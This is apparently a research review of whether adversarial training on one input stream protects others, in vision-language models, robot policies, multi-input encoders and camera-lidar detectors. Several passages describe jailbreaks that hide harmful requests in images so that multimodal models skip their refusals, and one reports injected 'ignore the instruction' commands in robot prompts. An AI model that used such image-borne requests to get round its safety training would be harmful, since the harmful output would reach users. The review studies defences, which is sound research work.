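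The two studies used quite different text attacks, which limits how closely their numbers can be compared. In the 2025 study, Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided replacing whole words because this often changes a sentence's meaning, as it did in 56.5% of such attacks in earlier work they cite. Some of the "errors" under text attack in the 2024 tests may therefore be reasonable responses to a sentence that now names something else. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not attack image and text together, and they warn that such attacks might still succeed against a pair of separately hardened encoders.

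### Harmful requests delivered through pictures

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with text examples. If a model also accepts images, a user can put part of a harmful request in an image, for instance as writing, and the model may answer it even if it refuses the typed version. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) asked in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* whether training on text alone could make models refuse these requests too.

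Their method is safety training, not adversarial training. The harmful prompts came from a fixed dataset, and no step searched for new prompts that would defeat the current model. The researchers call the method *textual unlearning*. It updates only the language model inside LLaVA and leaves the image encoder and the projection layer frozen. The loss has three parts:

$$L = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{keep}}.$$

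The first term is negative, so training raises the loss on harmful answers and makes them less likely. The second makes a suitable reply, such as a refusal, more likely. The third keeps the model's responses to ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

The researchers then tested the model on two sets of harmful requests that combine pictures and text, *Jailbreak in Pieces* and a small version of *JailBreakV*. The table gives attack success rates in percent, measured with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

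| Model | Text-only requests | *Jailbreak in Pieces* | *JailBreakV* subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, after textual unlearning | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6, original | 12.2 | 54.9 | 40.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6, after textual unlearning | 5.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Training without pictures thus prevented most of the image-text attacks that had worked before. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed within half a point of the original, but a reward model's estimate of how much people would like LLaVA-1.5's ordinary text answers fell from 0.49 to 0.31. Because the automatic judges sometimes labelled harmless answers as harmful, three volunteers also rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings supported the same conclusion.

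Chakraborty and colleagues go further and claim that adding pictures to the training brings no benefit and raises computing time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Their experiments support the claim of no benefit less well. Unlearning with pictures left attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 at 28.5% and 21.0%, but its harmful examples came only from FigStep, a small set of requests written inside images. The text training used a different and probably more varied set of harmful examples. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to refuse a varied collection of image-text requests, the rates fell to 7.9% and 6.8%, fairly close to those from textual unlearning. They acknowledge that the range of harmful content in the training data mattered more than whether it included pictures. They did not test unlearning on the varied image-text collection, which would have separated the two factors.

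The success rates were also measured on fixed sets of attacks, so an attacker who optimised new images against the retrained language model might succeed considerably more than 8% of the time.

### Why refusals can carry over when pixel robustness does not

LLaVA's projection layer converts image features into the same space as word embeddings, so a written request in a picture can reach the language model with roughly the same meaning as a typed one. Textual unlearning changes how the language model responds to that meaning, whichever stream it came from. This resembles the shared gain in the linear model, where training on one stream improved a layer that both used.

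Chakraborty and colleagues suggest another reason why unlearning generalises better than ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. Fine-tuning teaches the model a set reply to harmful prompts, but once it has produced a few harmful words, its general tendency to continue a text takes over. Unlearning directly lowers the probability of harmful words in a harmful context, so the model may change course partway through an answer. They give examples of models changing course this way, but offer the explanation as a hypothesis.

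An attack that alters pixels to make the model misdescribe a picture corrupts the image features before they reach the language model. Malik and colleagues compared the features that LLaVA's language model received from clean images with those from attacked versions of the same images. The average cosine similarity, a measure on which identical directions score 1, was only 0.53 with the standard CLIP encoder and about 0.95 with their hardened model. If the encoder turns a photograph of a dog into features that resemble a car, the language model may describe those features accurately and still misdescribe the photograph. The language model has nothing harmful to refuse, and text training never changed the encoder, where the error occurred.

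The same researchers tried a simple text-based defence, warning the model in the prompt that the image might contain adversarial changes. Under their strongest attack, this and similar prompt changes helped the model with a standard encoder only marginally.

Some attacks fall between these cases, using small pixel changes to make the model produce harmful text. Refusal training could help because the intended output is harmful, but the attacker can optimise the pixels to suppress the refusal. Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA with a hardened image encoder produced much less toxic text under such attacks, even without training on harmful requests. The hardening and the attacks both involved the image stream, so this result shows robustness to a new attacker goal, not to attacks on another stream.

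### Moving a hardened encoder into a language model

In their June 2026 study, Malik and colleagues attack only images, so they don't test whether robustness transfers to text attacks. They do show how much of an encoder's robustness remains when LLaVA uses it to write captions and answer questions.

The researchers first looked for a way to predict, with little computation, which encoders would work. They trained a linear map from each hardened encoder's features to CLIP's image embeddings, then tested how well attacked images could be classified by comparing their mapped features with text. Encoders adversarially pretrained on web-scale collections of images and captions did well, while those trained only on ImageNet, a labelled set of images without captions, did worse.

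They then built selected encoders into LLaVA. The table gives average captioning scores (CIDEr) and question-answering accuracy on clean images and under the strongest attack (budget 8/255).

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
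| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| AdvXL-H, image-text pretraining, then ImageNet | 82.89 | 32.93 | 44.58 | 21.28 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, image-text pretraining only | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.90 | 25.92 |

Malik and colleagues conclude from the ImageNet-trained encoder's results (7.26 and 10.12) that robustness learned on images alone does not transfer to multimodal reasoning. They call large-scale multimodal adversarial pretraining the critical factor. "Multimodal" here means that the training data pairs images with text, not that both are attacked.

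LLaVA worked poorly with this encoder even on clean images, which explains part of the gap. Under attack, it kept 13% of its captioning score and 28% of its accuracy on questions. With FARE it kept 15% and 29%, so the two encoders were about equally robust by this measure. With AdvXLCLIP-L it kept 43% and 50%, a difference that clean performance doesn't explain.

But the encoders also differ in size and in the amount of training data. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized model trained on ImageNet, while the AdvXL models had web-scale pretraining. The experiment has no image-only encoder trained on a similar scale, so its results cannot separate the effect of the captions from the effect of the quantity of data.

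Comparing the last two rows is more helpful because both encoders had the image-text pretraining. AdvXL-H is the larger encoder and then received further adversarial training on ImageNet, yet it did worse in every column. This suggests that a final round of image-only classification training can weaken features that the language model relies on. The result gives some support to the researchers' view, though it concerns the loss of useful features, not protection against text attacks.

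The researchers also adversarially trained the complete LLaVA model, starting from AdvXLCLIP-L. They recomputed image attacks against the whole model and updated the projection layer and the language model, but kept the image encoder frozen. Under the strongest attack, the captioning score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the two scores fell by 4.0 and 2.5 points. Updating the encoder as well lowered the captioning score under attack to 35.1, which they interpret as a sign that further training damages features that are already robust.

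This last experiment would be a good starting point for testing transfer. Its training on image attacks changes the weights that process the prompt, which hardening a separate encoder does not do, so it could plausibly improve or worsen robustness to text attacks.

### Adversarial training on image and text together

Two papers from 2025 apply adversarial training to both streams of multimodal language models. *E$^2$AT* (2025) combines PGD attacks on images with attacks on text while training LLaVA and another vision-language model, Bunny. FigStep, an attack that puts written requests into images, still succeeded 18% of the time against one version. With a larger perturbation the rate fell to zero, which the paper compares to cleaning the image before the model processes it. Training on pixel-level changes may therefore sometimes weaken an attack that relies on the meaning of the text in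 an image. But FigStep also arrives through the image, and the training covered both streams, so the result doesn't show transfer from one to the other.

*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) introduces SafeMLLM and evaluates it separately on attacks that optimise the image, attacks that optimise the text, and FigStep. It also mentions an option that needs less compute, applying existing adversarial training for language models to the text decoder alone. Testing this version under image attacks would show whether the carry-over that Chakraborty and colleagues found for safety training also holds for adversarial training. The test should include both images optimised to make the model misdescribe a scene and images that carry harmful requests, since a defence that stops the second kind would not necessarily stop the first.

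## Audio-video models, robot policies and encoders with many input types

There is less evidence on whether protection transfers between input streams in models other than camera-lidar detectors and CLIP. The most favourable results come from robot-control models, where training against errors in the robot's movements also helped the models handle some faulty images. But those tests used random disturbances instead of worst-case attacks, and the same training made the models worse at handling other faulty images.

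### Sound and video

In *Can Audio-Visual Integration Strengthen Robustness Under Multimodal Attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) attacked the sound, the video and both at once, and found that combining the two streams could make a model less robust. A limited search found no audio-video or audio-language study that trained a model against attacks on one stream and then tested it against attacks on the other.

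The closest figures are the Kinetics-Sounds results of Yang, Wei and colleagues, described earlier. Training against attacks on both streams helped far more under audio attacks than under video attacks. The small gain under video attacks could be the net result of a larger benefit from the video attacks in training and some harm from the audio attacks. Training two models, one against audio attacks only and one against video attacks only, would separate these effects.

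### Robot policies trained against faulty movements or faulty inputs

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a typed instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Researchers call such a model a *policy* and score it by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

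Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, trained π₀, an openly released policy, against disturbances in both its movements and its inputs. Movements are an output, so this is not quite cross-stream transfer as defined earlier, but it raises the same question of whether protection spreads.

π₀ generates a movement by starting from random numbers $A^0$ and gradually turning them into an action. During training, the network sees the images and instruction $o$ along with a partly finished movement $A^\tau = \tau A^1 + (1-\tau)A^0$, where $A^1$ is the movement that a demonstrator made. From these it learns to predict the difference $u = A^0 - A^1$. To train against faulty movements, the researchers shift the demonstrated movement by $\delta$ and use PGD to find the shift that most increases the error:

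$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.03} \big\| v_\theta(A^\tau + \tau\delta,\, o) - (u - \delta) \big\|^2.$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The images and the instruction stay clean throughout.

Training against faulty inputs uses altered images and reworded instructions. At each step, a selection rule picks the type of change that has recently raised the loss most, with a bonus for types it has rarely used. PGD then adds pixel noise of up to 8/255.

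PGD is used only in training. The 17 test disturbances are all random or fixed in advance, such as Gaussian noise, dead pixels, a rotated camera or a push on the arm. Even the "adversarial prompts" are just instructions with typos and distracting filler, not optimised by a search. The results therefore measure tolerance of noise and clutter, which may differ greatly from robustness under attack.

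The table groups the 17 disturbances and averages the success rates in each group, in percent.

| Training | Clean | Movements (5 types) | Images (6) | Surroundings (3) | Instructions (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 74.8 | 80.9 |
| Faulty movements only | 96.0 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| Faulty inputs only | 94.9 | 48.5 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 77.4 |
| Both | 95.5 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 76.9 | 88.5 |

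Guo and colleagues conclude that making a model more robust in one modality can also benefit others. They point out that the full method beat both partial versions on 14 of the 17 disturbances. But the full method trained on everything, so only the partial versions' results can show whether robustness transfers.

Training on faulty movements left the average success rate on faulty images almost unchanged (62.6 before, 62.0 after), but the effect varied widely by type of fault. Success rose by 20.0 points with dead pixels and 4.3 with Gaussian noise, and fell by 7.8 with colour changes, 9.2 with a rotated image and 11.4 with a shifted one. The researchers cite only the dead-pixel result as evidence of a benefit.

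In the other direction, training on faulty inputs raised success with faulty movements by 4.0 points. Most of this gain came from one disturbance, a constant offset in every movement, where success rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. Success on the other four disturbances rose by an average of 1.5 points.

The instruction scores are harder to explain. On its own, neither kind of training helped with reworded or cluttered instructions, and training on faulty inputs lowered the scores even though it included reworded instructions. Together, they raised success by 7.6 points. The two may reinforce each other, or separate training runs may differ by several points. The researchers do not describe repeated runs.

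Results also depended on how disturbances were selected for training. When the researchers trained π₀ on input disturbances chosen at random instead of by the selection rule, and left out PGD and faulty movements, success with altered instructions fell from 80.9% to 69.3%. They suggest that the policy overfitted to a few easy disturbances. Removing only the selection rule from the full method lowered average success across all 17 disturbances from 76.6% to 69.3%.

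They also call movements the most fragile modality because noise of 5% of the largest allowed movement made π₀ fail completely, although 5% of a movement is not comparable to 5% of a pixel's range. A plausible cause of the fragility is that recorded demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake, so one wrong movement can put a policy trained on them in a position absent from its training data, and the errors build up.

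### A defence that covers only vision

Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, an earlier defence for robot vision. It finds parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task but affect the policy's output, and paints over them before the policy acts. It raised π₀'s success by 4.0 points on average across the six image disturbances and by 0.0 on disturbances outside vision. They conclude that visual robustness alone doesn't carry over to other kinds of disturbance.

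The results for a second policy, OpenVLA, fit that conclusion less well. BYOVLA raised OpenVLA's average success with altered instructions from 55.4% to 62.4%, although success with faulty movements stayed about the same. A less cluttered image may make the task easier to work out when the wording is confusing.

BYOVLA edits images while the robot is running and does not change the policy's weights. It therefore cannot cause the shift in reliance that makes adversarial training on one stream risky for another, and its results provide little evidence about whether such training would help or harm.

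### Training on text, then on images

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, trained three policies on disturbed instructions, then disturbed images, then clean data. They drew the disturbances at random or wrote them by hand, and made them gradually more severe. They did not search for worst-case disturbances in training or testing.

The table shows the change in success rate from each original policy, in percentage points. An asterisk marks disturbances not included in training.

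| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: inserted commands | +18.2 | +79.3 | +38.3 |
| Text: gibberish and odd symbols | +22.6 | +4.5 | +30.6 |
| Text: irrelevant or repeated sentences* | +15.3 | +43.5 | +16.4 |
| Text: small changes of wording* | +4.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Image: noise and colour | +1.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Image: covered areas | +5.3 | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| Image: shift, rotation, cropping | +6.7 | +5.3 | +18.8 |
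| Image: noise that varies by frame* | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.4 |

The gains were consistent for text but uneven for vision, partly because some policies had little room to improve. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, already succeeded about 95% of the time with noisy or recoloured images. Limited room to improve doesn't explain the results for OpenVLA, which succeeded 45% of the time when parts of the image were covered and 25% when images were shifted, rotated or cropped, yet gained only 5 to 7 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that their training included too few kinds of visual damage.

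Even within vision, protection did not extend to much stronger noise. In their own benchmark, OpenVLA succeeded 65.0% of the time with Gaussian noise after training, almost the same as before. With the stronger noise that Guo and colleagues used, it succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 60.9% for Guo and colleagues' method. The scores that Xie and colleagues list for the original policies and the rival methods match Guo and colleagues' published figures to the decimal, so they may not come from new runs, and small differences between the two methods deserve little weight.

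The experiment can't show whether training on disturbed text changed robustness to disturbed images, because every tested version had trained on both. But at one stage of the procedure, the policy has trained on disturbed text alone. Saving the policy at that stage and testing it with disturbed images would provide the missing result, at least for random disturbances.

The results by stage also show why such a test needs a control policy that receives only the extra clean training. After the text and image stages, OpenVLA succeeded 45.0% of the time under the image disturbances it had trained on, compared with 47.0% for the original policy. The final stage, on clean data, raised its success rate to 51.3%. A control might have gained just as much, as happened with CLIP under text attacks, but the researchers did not train one.

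They also measured how far different training objectives pull the weights in the same direction, which bears directly on transfer. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients, with respect to the weights, of the losses under disturbances of streams A and B. A small training step of size $\eta$ against disturbances of A changes the loss under disturbances of B by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A^\top g_B.$$

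The step helps stream B if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions and harms it if they point in broadly opposite ones. For the original OpenVLA, the cosine similarity between the gradients for clean and disturbed data was 0.092 for text and 0.511 for images. Ordinary training would therefore initially help more with faulty images than with faulty text. The researchers did not compare the gradients for disturbed text and disturbed images with each other, and the two figures alone would allow a similarity anywhere between about −0.81 and 0.90.

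### Policies that pay little attention to the instruction

Some of the policies that Fei and colleagues tested seemed robust to reworded instructions because they largely ignored the instructions. Across all ten policies, rewording lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. OpenVLA lost 49.7 points, π₀ lost 33.2 and OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6.

To find out why OpenVLA-OFT did so well, the researchers deleted the instruction. The success rate barely changed on the group of LIBERO tasks that involve picking out different objects, and it fell substantially only on tasks with many steps. They then changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene. The success rate dropped nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. These policies had apparently learned which movement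 goes with which scene, so the wording made little difference.

OpenVLA-OFT was nevertheless extremely sensitive to some added text. In Xie and colleagues' tests, inserting a command to ignore the instruction cut its success rate from 96.5% to 1.5%. The policy probably wasn't obeying the command, because a harmless description of the room cut success almost as much, to 1.8%, while repeating the original instruction left it at 95.0%. The unfamiliar text may have disrupted the policy. A developer who had seen only the test with deleted instructions might have concluded that the text stream needed no defense.

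This ambiguity also affects the large gains against text attacks after training. A policy could resist inserted commands because it has learned to find the real instruction, or because it has learned to ignore text and act on the scene. Both would raise success on LIBERO, where the task can often be inferred from the scene. Changing the goal would distinguish them, since only a policy that still reads the instruction would pick up the new target, the tomato sauce.

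Cameras showed the opposite pattern. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the scene camera, leaving the one on the robot's wrist, three policies still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. The wrist camera can therefore partly compensate for losing the scene view. Training against attacks on the scene camera could make a policy depend more on the wrist camera, so an evaluator should attack the two views separately as well as together.

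### Encoders that share one embedding space

UniBind, ImageBind and LanguageBind map several kinds of input into a shared embedding space, where the sound of barking lies near a picture of a dog. When they are used for classification, each decision depends on one input, so they are not fused models. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* tested these models with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, then added a small trainable network, or head, for each type of input in UniBind.

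For an input $x_m$ of type $m$, the calibrated model chooses the class

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos\big(h_m(\phi_m(x_m)),\, c_k\big),$$

where $\phi_m$ is the encoder, $h_m$ is the new head and $c_k$ is a fixed embedding that represents class $k$. Training changes only $h_m$. The table gives UniBind's accuracy in percent before and after one version of this calibration, which trains the heads to classify attacked inputs correctly.

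| Input | Original, clean | Original, attacked (2/255) | Calibrated, clean | Calibrated, attacked (2/255) | Calibrated, attacked (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9 | 4.0 | 63.8 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7 | 17.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 61.5 |
| Point clouds | 71.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 53.4 | 61.5 |
| Thermal images | 72.9 | 8.9 | 74.5 | 93.0 | 98.6 |
| Sound | 70.6 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 48.3 |

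Before calibration, the damage also depended on the model. On the same video dataset, attacks of 2/255 cut UniBind's accuracy by about half and LanguageBind's from 43.6% to 0.6%. These figures support the researchers' conclusion that a unified representation alone does not guarantee resilience across modalities.

The figures after calibration are less trustworthy. Accuracy on thermal images rose from 74.5% on clean data to 98.6% under the largest attack, and a true worst-case attack can't raise accuracy. The researchers generated the training attacks in advance and did not recompute them as the heads changed. The test attacks probably weren't aimed at the new heads either.

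The thermal dataset has only two classes, which may explain the near-perfect score. An attack meant to push each image towards the wrong class leaves different traces in each class, and the head could learn to infer the correct class from them. The gains therefore do not show that any input became robust, even the calibrated one.

Whatever the true gains, this design prevents transfer in classification. Training the audio head leaves the encoders, the class embeddings and the heads for other inputs unchanged, so accuracy on attacked images stays exactly the same. This resembles the result for CLIP's separately hardened encoders, where transfer was close to zero. Training the audio head could still affect a search that uses a sound to find a matching picture, because it would move the sound's embedding but not the pictures' embeddings.

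### Why faulty movements and faulty images are linked

The linear model predicted positive transfer when training has to improve a part that both streams use and cannot just shift weight between them. Training π₀ on faulty movements seems to meet both conditions. Images and instructions both pass through the network that produces the movement, and the training disturbs neither, so it does not directly push the policy to favour one over the other. As expected, average success with faulty images and altered instructions hardly fell, but it did not rise either, so sharing a network was not enough to spread protection.

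Guo and colleagues offer an explanation for the gains they did find, and it has no counterpart in the linear model. A robot acts repeatedly, and each movement changes what its cameras see next. If faulty movements push the arm off course, the policy receives images that differ from those in its demonstrations, and training on altered images could help it cope. Likewise, a faulty image causes a wrong movement, and training on faulty movements could help the policy recover.

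An object detector that processes each frame separately has no such loop, since a false camera image doesn't alter the next lidar scan. The robot results are therefore weak evidence that hardening a detector's camera input would protect its lidar input.

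## Where attacks succeed after one stream has been hardened

When the camera is well defended, an attacker can target the lidar instead, aim for a different kind of error, or make a change that the training didn't cover. How much hardening one stream protects the whole model depends on how well these alternatives work and how difficult they are to carry out.

### The attacker's choice

Let $q_s(r)$ be the success rate of an attack on stream $s$ against the model from training regime $r$, and let $c_s$ be the cost of one attempt. An attacker who gets a single attempt and can spend at most $C$ picks

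$$s^* = \arg\max_{s:\; c_s \le C} q_s(r).$$

An attacker who can carry out every attack usually succeeds through the stream that sets the weakest-stream score. Hardening any other stream does not stop that attacker, and it helps them if it makes the weakest stream less robust.

An attacker who can keep trying may care more about the average cost per success, $c_s / q_s(r)$. In the invented example below, each attempt costs 50 on the camera and 600 on the lidar.

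| Model | Camera: success rate, cost per success | Lidar: success rate, cost per success | Attacker's cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50%, 100 | 60%, 1,000 | Camera, 100 |
| Lidar hardened | 50%, 100 | 30%, 2,000 | Camera, 100 |
| Camera hardened | 10%, 500 | 60%, 1,000 | Camera, 500 |
| Camera hardened further, no transfer | 4%, 1,250 | 60%, 1,000 | Lidar, 1,000 |
| Camera hardened further, negative transfer | 4%, 1,250 | 75%, 800 | Lidar, 800 |

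In the undefended model, lidar attacks succeed more often than camera attacks, but a success through the camera costs a tenth as much. This attacker therefore uses the camera, and halving the success rate of lidar attacks makes no difference. Hardening the camera raises the attacker's costs until the lidar becomes cheaper to attack. Beyond that point, more camera training gains nothing, and negative transfer lowers the cost of a success through the lidar from 1,000 to 800. That is still eight times the original cost through the camera, so camera training can be worthwhile even when it weakens the lidar.

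The calculation assumes that every attempt costs the same, but an attacker can reuse a laser rig or a printed sticker, which lowers the cost per attempt.

The real-world cost of an attack also differs by sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* concentrates on the camera because anyone can print a patch cheaply, whereas earlier attacks on lidar needed photodiodes and laser diodes, or an industrial 3D printer. Attackers may therefore still prefer to target the camera, even though it is less informative than lidar for 3D detection.

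### Switching to another stream

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, measured how adding a camera to a lidar detector changes an attacker's best option. They designed a textured object to sit on a car's roof and rendered it into the photograph and the lidar scan. A single object had to work on every car in a dataset, so the attacker would not need to know the scene in advance. The fused detector, MMF, extracts image and lidar features with separate networks, then projects the image features into 3D space and combines them with the lidar features.

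The researchers optimised the object's shape and colours using gradients from the lidar network, the image network or both. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the car underneath or reported at least one phantom, an object that wasn't there. They tested on KITTI and XENITH, a larger dataset from self-driving cars in North American cities. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Detector | Object optimised for | KITTI | XENITH |
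|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.23 | 32.60 |
| Camera and lidar | Neither (random object) | 7.64 | 9.17 |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.11 | 15.33 |
| Camera and lidar | Image | 28.43 | 49.59 |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.68 | 49.76 |

Adding the camera cut the success rate of lidar-optimised objects by about 70% on KITTI and by half on XENITH. But objects optimised against both sensors succeeded more often than attacks on the lidar-only detector had, slightly more on KITTI and much more on XENITH.

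An attacker could use the new route even without access to the detector. An object that Tu and colleagues optimised on XENITH succeeded 18.22% of the time on KITTI, more often than the object optimised specifically for KITTI's lidar.

Every object appeared in both sensors, so these are not strict single-stream attacks. Gradients from the image network could also change the object's shape, which the lidar measures, so the image-optimised object may have succeeded partly through the lidar. The experiment is also indirect evidence about adversarial training, because it changed the detector's inputs, not the attacks the detector trained on.

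The direct evidence comes from the hardened models described earlier. For example, Wang and colleagues' detectors lost robustness to lidar attacks after adversarial training on images, and CLIP's weakest stream changed from images to text. These results measure how well each attack works after training. Inferring from them that an attacker would switch streams requires assuming that the attacker can access the other stream and has the budget to attack it.

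### Which sensor is easier to attack?

*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) also reports that image attacks were more damaging than lidar attacks. The study placed an adversarial object on car roofs to attack two detectors. Frustum-PointNet finds cars in the image first and then examines the lidar points in each region. EPNet processes both inputs in parallel and merges their features at several stages. Attacking both sensors lowered average precision on the easiest cars from 91% to 29% for Frustum-PointNet and from nearly 96% to 22% for EPNet.

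Lidar-only attacks were much less effective against EPNet than against Frustum-PointNet, although the researchers allowed a larger object in the attack on EPNet. They suggest that EPNet's image features helped it resist changes to the lidar. This fits what Tu and colleagues found when they added a camera.

Newer detectors differ in which sensor is weak. *AdvMTO* reports an experiment in which researchers optimised an adversarial traffic cone for each detector and inserted it into nuScenes scenes. It replaced the normal cone in the camera image, the lidar data or both. The table gives the detector's average confidence that a cone was present.

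| Adversarial cone appears in | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Lidar only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

An attacker limited to one sensor would choose the lidar against BEVFusion and the camera against DeepInteraction. This difference may partly reflect how well each cone was optimised, and both detectors were undefended. Still, a developer who assumed cameras were the weak point and hardened only the camera in both detectors would have left BEVFusion's more vulnerable sensor, the lidar, unprotected.

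*Fusion is Not Enough* also found DeepInteraction more vulnerable to camera patches than one version of BEVFusion. A patch one metre square on the back of a vehicle lowered confidence in that vehicle by 83% for DeepInteraction and 69% for BEVFusion. TransFusion's confidence fell the most, by 89%, although another study had found it more robust than BEVFusion to patches on the image. These figures come from one target vehicle in one driving scene, so they are weak evidence for ranking the detectors. The evidence that camera patches can work is stronger, since confidence fell by at least 69% in all six fused detectors.

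How much a detector relies on a sensor does not reliably predict how dangerous an attack on that sensor will be. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, paired the images and lidar scans of 600 KITTI samples in every combination, so that the two sensors usually showed different scenes. The detector AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes correctly according to the lidar. Yet small, optimised changes to the image alone made AVOD miss 94% of the vehicles it had previously detected. A developer who had seen only the first result might have decided that the camera needed no defence.

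Park and colleagues chose image attacks partly because they considered lidar attacks on AVOD easier. Wang and colleagues also found that lidar was AVOD's weaker sensor, and suspected that its overhead-map representation was the reason. With other representations, lidar's apparent robustness can depend on whether the attacker moves points or adds them. According to *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), lidar-only detectors that group points into vertical columns, called pillars, resist perturbations of existing points well, but the coarseness of the columns makes these detectors susceptible to injected points.

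The overhead view alone does not determine whether a lidar attack succeeds either. MMF also detects objects from above, but on KITTI an object optimised to attack its lidar input did little better than a random one. This is probably because Tu and colleagues' attacker could only reshape one object on a vehicle's roof, whereas Wang and colleagues let theirs move points throughout the scan.

Many detectors also combine several lidar scans, or sweeps, so a test that alters only the current sweep can underestimate an attack. BEVFusion uses the current sweep and nine earlier ones. In *AdvMTO*, switching from the normal to the adversarial cone lowered BEVFusion's confidence by 0.263 when the cone appeared in every sweep, but by 0.136, about half as much, when it appeared in only the current one.

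Zhou and colleagues attribute the camera's greater vulnerability in camera-radar detectors to the order of processing. The detectors they tested commonly propose objects from the image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal, so many false radar points never reach the fused features. Adding 50% more radar points lowered the mAP of one detector, CRN, by 7%, while strong vertical motion blur on the camera lowered it by 25%. Neither disturbance was an optimised attack. An attacker who knew the matching rule could place false radar points where the camera already proposes an object, and these might do more harm than random ones.

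### Aiming for another kind of error

Tu and colleagues also tried to defend the fused detector. Because of rendering, building a strong new object at every training step would have taken too much computation, so they kept one object throughout and updated it five times for each detector update. On XENITH, this adversarial training cut attack success from 49.76% to 14.97%. Adding *feature denoising*, layers in the image network that smooth out disturbances in its features, cut it further to 10.82%. Average precision on clean data fell only from 84.64% to 83.97%.

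The combined defence worked much better against hidden cars than against phantoms. The share of cars that the attack hid fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, but the share of attacks that produced a phantom fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Phantoms featured in about 70% of the successful attacks, up from about a quarter before the defence.

Adversarial training removed most of the missed cars but cut the rate of phantoms by only a third, which left phantoms as the main remaining problem. Some of those phantoms may have little to do with the attack's optimisation. A random object on the roof made the undefended detector report phantoms 4.15% of the time, more than half the rate that remained after training.

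Tu and colleagues blame the remaining phantoms partly on wrong matches between pixels and lidar points. To combine the sensors, the detector must match image features to lidar points. A nearby car roof and a patch of road far behind it can be adjacent in an image. If the match is off by a few pixels, features from the adversarial object attach to a lidar point on the distant road, and the detector may report a vehicle there.

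They give two reasons for such mismatches. Each image feature draws on an area around its pixel, so the object affects features beyond its own outline. A spinning lidar also collects its points over time, while the camera captures the whole image at once. By the time the lidar measures some of the points, the car has moved, so those points no longer line up exactly with the image.

This would explain why adversarial training helped less with phantoms, since the training can make image features more robust without correcting where the detector puts them. Tu and colleagues offer this explanation as a belief, which could be tested by correcting the matches and counting the phantoms again. If they are right, the remedy is a fusion step that accounts for geometry and timing, and training on more attacks may help little. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also lists feature alignment and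 projection among the places where fusion creates new openings for attack. An attacker could also target the alignment directly, and *AdvMTO* cites work on attacks that disturb the synchronisation between sensors.

Phantoms are not always the more stubborn error. Park and colleagues attacked AVOD's image input either to hide objects or to create phantoms at chosen places:

| Defence | Hiding attacks that succeeded | Phantom attacks that succeeded |
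|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 89% |
| Training on fog, snow and other distortions | 92% | 85% |
| Kim and Ghosh's loss | 87% | 81% |
| Kim and Ghosh's loss and fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Every defence reduced phantom attacks at least as much as hiding attacks, and Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer more than halved phantom attacks. An attacker facing that model would try to hide objects instead. These results may differ from Tu and colleagues' partly because creating a phantom in AVOD was already harder, requiring more than four times as much distortion per pixel as hiding an object. Park and colleagues also allowed phantoms only where the lidar had recorded some points, which excludes the easiest cases.

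Both studies measured the two errors before and after training, so they observed the change in balance directly. It is less certain how often an attacker could succeed by aiming only to create phantoms. Tu and colleagues designed their object to hide the car and create phantoms at the same time, and they do not report optimising a new object against the hardened detector for phantoms alone. Such an object might succeed more than 7.53% of the time.

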